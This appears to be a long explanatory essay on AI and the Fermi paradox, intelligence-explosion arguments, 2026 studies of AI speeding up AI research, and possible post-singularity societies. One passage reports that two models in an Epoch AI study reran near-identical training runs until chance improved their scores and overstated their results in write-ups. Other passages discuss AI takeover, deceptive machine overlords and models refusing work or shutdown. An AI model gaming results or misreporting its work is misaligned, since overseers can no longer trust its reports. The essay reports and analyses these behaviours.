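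Arthur's "zombie AI" is a less violent possibility. In the April 2025 episode of Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur, he considered ancient machines that have outlasted their makers and might still be hidden around the galaxy, some abandoned and some still copying themselves. An abandoned machine that does not spread would be very hard to find; no telescope on Earth could see a 10-kilogram probe drifting among the asteroids, for example. A machine that kept copying itself would be much easier to find because its copies would eventually be everywhere.

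Small probes of this sort are compatible with the silence but do not fully explain it. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* describes a paper by the Austrian researcher Sergey Ivliev, who suggests that advanced aliens may have left exploration to superintelligent AI. That could explain the absence of alien visitors, but not the absence of large engineering works around other stars, unless the machines also preferred to stay small.

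### AI as the great filter

The economist Robin Hanson used the term "great filter" for a step so hard to pass that few or no lineages get from dead matter to a visible interstellar civilization. Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposed in 2024 that AI might be that step. He argued in The Conversation that AI improves much faster than a species can settle other planets, so superintelligence arrives while everyone still lives in one place. In his scenario, competing nations hand military decisions to AI systems, and a war escalates and destroys the civilization and its machines.

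Garrett estimates that a technological civilization might typically last less than 100 years. He counts from about 1960, when humans could send and receive signals between the stars, to 2040, when he estimates superintelligence will arrive. His paper gives a somewhat longer range of 100 to 200 years. If a new broadcasting civilization appeared somewhere in our galaxy every 25 years and each one lasted a century, only about four would exist at any time, too few and too far apart for us to have much chance of hearing one.

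But the lifetime is based on a single civilization, ours, which has not ended. The filter also has to stop almost every civilization. If 10,000 had reached this stage and only one in a thousand survived, ten would still remain, and one of them could have sent probes to every star long ago.

The AI might also survive its makers. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises this problem, since a machine culture that replaced its makers should leave signs of its own activity in space. Garrett agrees that machines would be especially well suited to interstellar travel, and he takes the lack of any sign of them as further evidence that something stops civilizations within a few centuries. However, his theory is supposed to explain this lack of signs, so the lack cannot also show that AI is the cause, and a filter at the origin of life would produce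 the same result.

Garrett's version works only if the AI dies too, as it does in his war. A successful takeover of the kind people usually fear would not keep the galaxy quiet. The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that AI might not be expansionist, because evolution did not shape it. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* answers that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators would probably have some interest in expanding. This objection is strong for a paperclip maximizer but weaker for the system in Arthur's version of *Elysium*, which could kill everyone on its list and then go on running an empty habitat.

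Others think a victorious AI might hide. *The Dark Planet* contains a reply arguing that an advanced AI civilization would either conceal itself completely or collapse, and that it might find exploring virtual worlds more efficient than crossing space. This may be true of some machines, but it would explain the silence only if it were true of nearly all of them, including those with the open-ended goals that make AI seem dangerous.

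The quiet sky is therefore some evidence against machines that consume galaxies. The evidence is weaker for our own galaxy, because nobody would be here to observe the sky if a maximizer had already arrived. But we could still see a distant galaxy in which machines had enclosed most of the stars, and astronomers have found none. Their absence does not show that AI is safe on Earth, since we would also see none if we were the first to build it.

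### Where Arthur stands

Arthur has connected AI with the Fermi paradox since the channel's first year, but he has not made it his whole answer. SFIA's *Fermi Paradox Apocalypse How* (2015) considers AI alongside biological warfare, nuclear weapons and grey goo. In *The 10 Best Great Filters That Could Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Arthur (2025) ranked the late filters first, grouped as surviving technology, surviving ourselves, and expanding beyond the home system. He ranked the evolution of intelligence that produces technology second. Most of the others are steps that life on Earth has already passed, such as the first living cells and sexual reproduction.

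The ranking makes Arthur less reassuring about the future than his argument about Skynet might suggest. If the hardest step were the origin of life, humanity would already be past it, but a late filter could still be ahead of us. However, AI shares first place with every other way a technological species might destroy itself or fail to spread, so the ranking does not show that Arthur agrees with Garrett.

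Arthur remarks in *Machine Rebellion* that nobody seems to be gathering up the universe's resources. This suggests he would resist Garrett's conclusion, since by that reasoning a machine that wiped out its makers and survived ought to be visible.

Arthur has given rogue machines only brief attention in his broader surveys. The May 2025 episode of Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur on explanations he loves or rejects spends 80 seconds on berserkers and zombie AI together. *After the Singularity* has a chapter of about two minutes on the Fermi paradox and what he calls the "silent singularity". The phrase suggests civilizations that go quiet after an intelligence explosion, but including that possibility in a survey doesn't mean he endorses it. The same episode includes an AI utopia and an AI wasteland among its possible futures.

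## Superintelligence and the societies that might follow it

Arthur's utopias and wastelands are set in a world where machines are far more intelligent than humans. Whether that can happen depends on how much each generation of AI helps build the next.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good published the best-known version of the argument in 1966. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would be "left far behind".

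The argument needs an assumption about the size of each improvement. Suppose one machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

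Bostrom put the argument as a formula:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. If the machine does its own design work, the effort applied rises in step with its intelligence. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and each year adds the same amount. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, each doubling comes sooner than the last. In Bostrom's version of this last case, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. No real machine could become infinitely intelligent, so the model must stop being accurate at some point.

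### Arthur on limits

In 2016, Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur based its definition of the singularity on faster processors. By 2025, Arthur was describing intelligence that "explodes beyond human comprehension", a description that is easier to defend because it doesn't mention processors. He also asked whether a singularity is inevitable. *After the Singularity* has a five-minute chapter on limits and roadblocks and another four minutes on the limits of superintelligence itself, which together are longer than his account of the four societies that might follow.

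### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then quickly far surpass it. He thinks such an unusual prediction needs very strong evidence. Fast growth often stops. For example, in a model published in 1960, the world's population became infinite in 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

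Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a computer chip rose eighteen-fold.

The chip figure supports Thorstad less than it seems. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, so they rose roughly three-million-fold over the same period. Although each doubling took more effort, each added transistor took far less. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per added unit, so in his terms chips became easier to improve. Thorstad's reply to Bostrom therefore has to rest on the separate point that intelligence does not rise in step with hardware.

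He has good evidence for this. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But whether gains look linear depends on the units. In the Elo system for rating players, every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, it is hard to say whether intelligence is growing exponentially.

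Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. An AI might write code in seconds and still wait months for a chip factory. Physics sets further limits, since circuits overheat and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers for relying on a single example. Chalmers noted that Alan Turing helped invent the computer while an average person would have designed nothing of importance, so a small difference in ability can have large results. Thorstad answers that Turing worked at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

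Thorstad repeated his case in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety. A year later, researchers had begun to measure how much AI was speeding up its own development.

### Evidence from 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence of a feedback loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending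 on the method, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose that doubling the pace of research takes a year. If each later doubling needs the same amount of work, the second will take six months, the third three months, and the pace will become infinite within two years. If each doubling instead needs twice as much work as the last, every doubling will take a year. Growth would still be very fast, but the pace would never become infinite. METR measured roughly one doubling, which is too little to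 tell these cases apart.

Bottlenecks would matter less if AI could get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems, including selecting training data and training language models. The AI being tested planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, kept the same in every run, wrote the code. The study also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding AI. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours.

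The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, and the humans' cost $9,123. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so these problems may not have required invention. The problems also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, efficiency fell by about half, though with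 so few problems this could be chance.

Putting the three-month doubling into an existing forecasting model raised the model's estimated probability of a runaway driven by better research judgment alone from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn present this as a naive extrapolation, which assumes that skill at choosing small experiments on one chip grows at the same rate as skill at choosing the huge ones that AI companies run.

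In a harder test, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the human method, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

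Both models also reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more successful than they were. This matters for runaway growth because if people have to check every result, research can go only as fast as the checking. Two newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still did not fully match it. However, Epoch compared the models with one published success, and most human research ideas fail too. A fairer comparison would give a second human team the same problem and the same 3,000 hours.

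An AI company could also run thousands of copies of a model at once, which might make up for a low success rate. *IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some evidence against this. It compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what human researchers in the same fields went on to do. Performance leveled off well below the human level, even with groups of AI agents up to 17 times larger. The agents often picked the same problems as people but seldom the same concrete approaches. The comparison may penalize some good ideas, though, because an untried approach is not necessarily bad.

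Checking could become the slow step in other sciences too. If AI saved a scientist seven hours of a 40-hour week, output could rise by about a fifth, provided nothing else limited it. But if the scientist used that time to develop new ideas and the laboratory could test no more than before, only the backlog of untested hypotheses would grow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

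Bostrom thought a takeoff would probably take between minutes and a few years. The 2026 evidence does not support a takeoff within minutes, hours or days, but it is compatible with one over several years. Thorstad's confidence that growth will slow looks less justified now than when he published his paper.

### Four futures

In *After the Singularity*, Arthur names four societies that might follow: an AI utopia, a digital heaven, an AI wasteland and a hybrid civilization. He spends only 73 to 98 seconds on each, but other writers have explored similar futures at length.

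The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has described something like the AI utopia, in which machines reverse aging and end hunger and poverty. But producing enough for everyone would not guarantee that everyone got a share. Thorstad points out that if AI caused explosive economic growth, a few technology companies could get most of the gains, and human workers might not earn enough to live on. Some writers have therefore proposed that AI companies promise to share any profits above a certain level.

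A digital heaven would depend on mind uploading, in which a scanner would record a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to simulate it. The simulation would have the person's memories and character, but philosophers disagree about whether it would be the same person. If the scan left the original alive, there would be two people with the same past, and the original would still grow old and die. If surgeons instead replaced the brain with electronics one cell at a time, it would be hard to say when the original person had gone.

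People who believe a singularity is near face a practical version of this question, because companies already offer to preserve brains for later uploading. Thorstad notes that freezing or scanning a living person's brain is fatal, and that the company might go out of business before anyone could revive the customer. A longer wait makes preservation a riskier choice. An uploaded person would also depend completely on whoever ran the computer, who could pause, copy or edit them.

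Uploading is one of several ways to leave biology behind. In *Post-Biological Civilizations*, Arthur (2025) spends less than two minutes on the singularity and about eight minutes on other paths.

An AI wasteland could come from a war or from a machine like the paperclip maximizer. Thorstad argues that slower growth in AI would make such a catastrophe less likely, because no single machine could take over the world before rivals and governments could react. But a wasteland does not require superintelligence. The mindless system in Arthur's version of *Elysium* could kill a large part of humanity just by following its programming.

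In a hybrid civilization, people and machines would mix, and some people would become cyborgs, with machine parts in their bodies or brains. Those parts might let humans keep up with AI, but only to a point. A brain cell takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, and a computer chip performs millions of operations in that time. If every decision had to pass through the biological part of a cyborg's mind, that part would limit how fast the cyborg could decide.

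### Who is in charge

Human-machine teaming, the subject of Arthur's 2021 episode, is milder than a hybrid civilization because the person and the machine stay separate. A worker can leave a team more easily than a cyborg could remove an implant they relied on for memory. But a team lasts only as long as the human adds something. The experts in *TasteVal* were in effect working in such teams, planning experiments for an AI to carry out. When Opus 5.5 took over the planning, the results came faster and cost about a thirtieth as much.

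Humans and machines could coexist without working together, which would require less of people. But the two groups would still share land and energy, and people who contributed nothing would have little to bargain with.

Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur's *Machine Overlords & Post-Discontent Societies* describes a future in which people might not know they had lost control. Arthur calls it the "dark reflection" of a utopia in which nothing is scarce. Deception or brainwashing keeps people from realizing that they are deprived or oppressed. A happiness survey could not distinguish this society from an AI utopia, since people in both would say they were content. A better test is whether people can find out how their society works and change it. The pods in *Machine Rebellion*, where robots feed everyone pleasant simulations, would fail this test even if the robots meant well.

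A society could also refuse to have intelligent machines. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, humans win a war against thinking machines, ban them, and train people to do the calculations instead. In *After the Singularity*, Arthur lists resistance as one of three responses to a singularity, along with adaptation and surrender. A war would probably give a ban strong public support, but keeping it would be difficult. Any group that secretly built an AI would gain an advantage over everyone who obeyed, and the temptation would grow as computers became cheaper. The ban would also need a definition of a thinking machine that covered dangerous systems without outlawing ordinary medical software.

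### The talking toaster

A ban might also mean destroying machines that could suffer. Toward the end of *Machine Rebellion*, from Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur, Arthur considers robots that simply dislike their work and want to leave. He says this would put people in an ethically awkward position. Nobody thinks using a toaster is slavery, but it is harder to explain why using a machine that can hold a conversation would not be.

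Arthur warns that people can take either side's reasoning too far. Someone who sides with the toaster may end up trying to liberate the cat, because comfortable captivity is still captivity, while someone who sides with the toaster's owner may end up defending forced labor on the grounds that children do chores and prisoners make license plates. Arthur doesn't say where to draw the line, but he suggests that the definition of "human" might need to expand.

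Moral status matters here, meaning that a being's interests count for their own sake. Conversation is poor evidence of it. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of pain and longing, so they could talk convincingly about feelings whether or not they had any. The absence of complaints is also poor evidence that a model lacks moral status, because a developer can train it not to complain.

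Engineers might try to avoid the problem by building a robot that loves its work. This resembles the post-discontent society, where nobody complains either. One difference is that the overlords suppress wishes that people would otherwise have, while a robot built to love mining never wanted anything else. Arthur's toaster example does not resolve whether this difference makes it acceptable to build such a robot.

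*Coexistence of Humans & AI*, by Arthur and Guern, adds a practical side to the moral question. People can own a toaster without considering its wishes, but living alongside another mind means taking some account of what it wants.

AI companies disagree about this in public. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. Anthropic intended it for rare, extreme cases, and the user can immediately start a new conversation. The company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and it added the feature as a precaution. The feature inconveniences users very little, but giving a model the right to refuse work or avoid being shut down would be far more disruptive.

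Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In an August 2025 essay, he warned that models that merely seem conscious could lead people to campaign for AI rights, and he urged developers not to build such models.

A model that can end a conversation may seem to users to have feelings, an impression Suleyman wants developers to avoid. But if a model could suffer, training it never to seem conscious would hide the suffering without stopping it.
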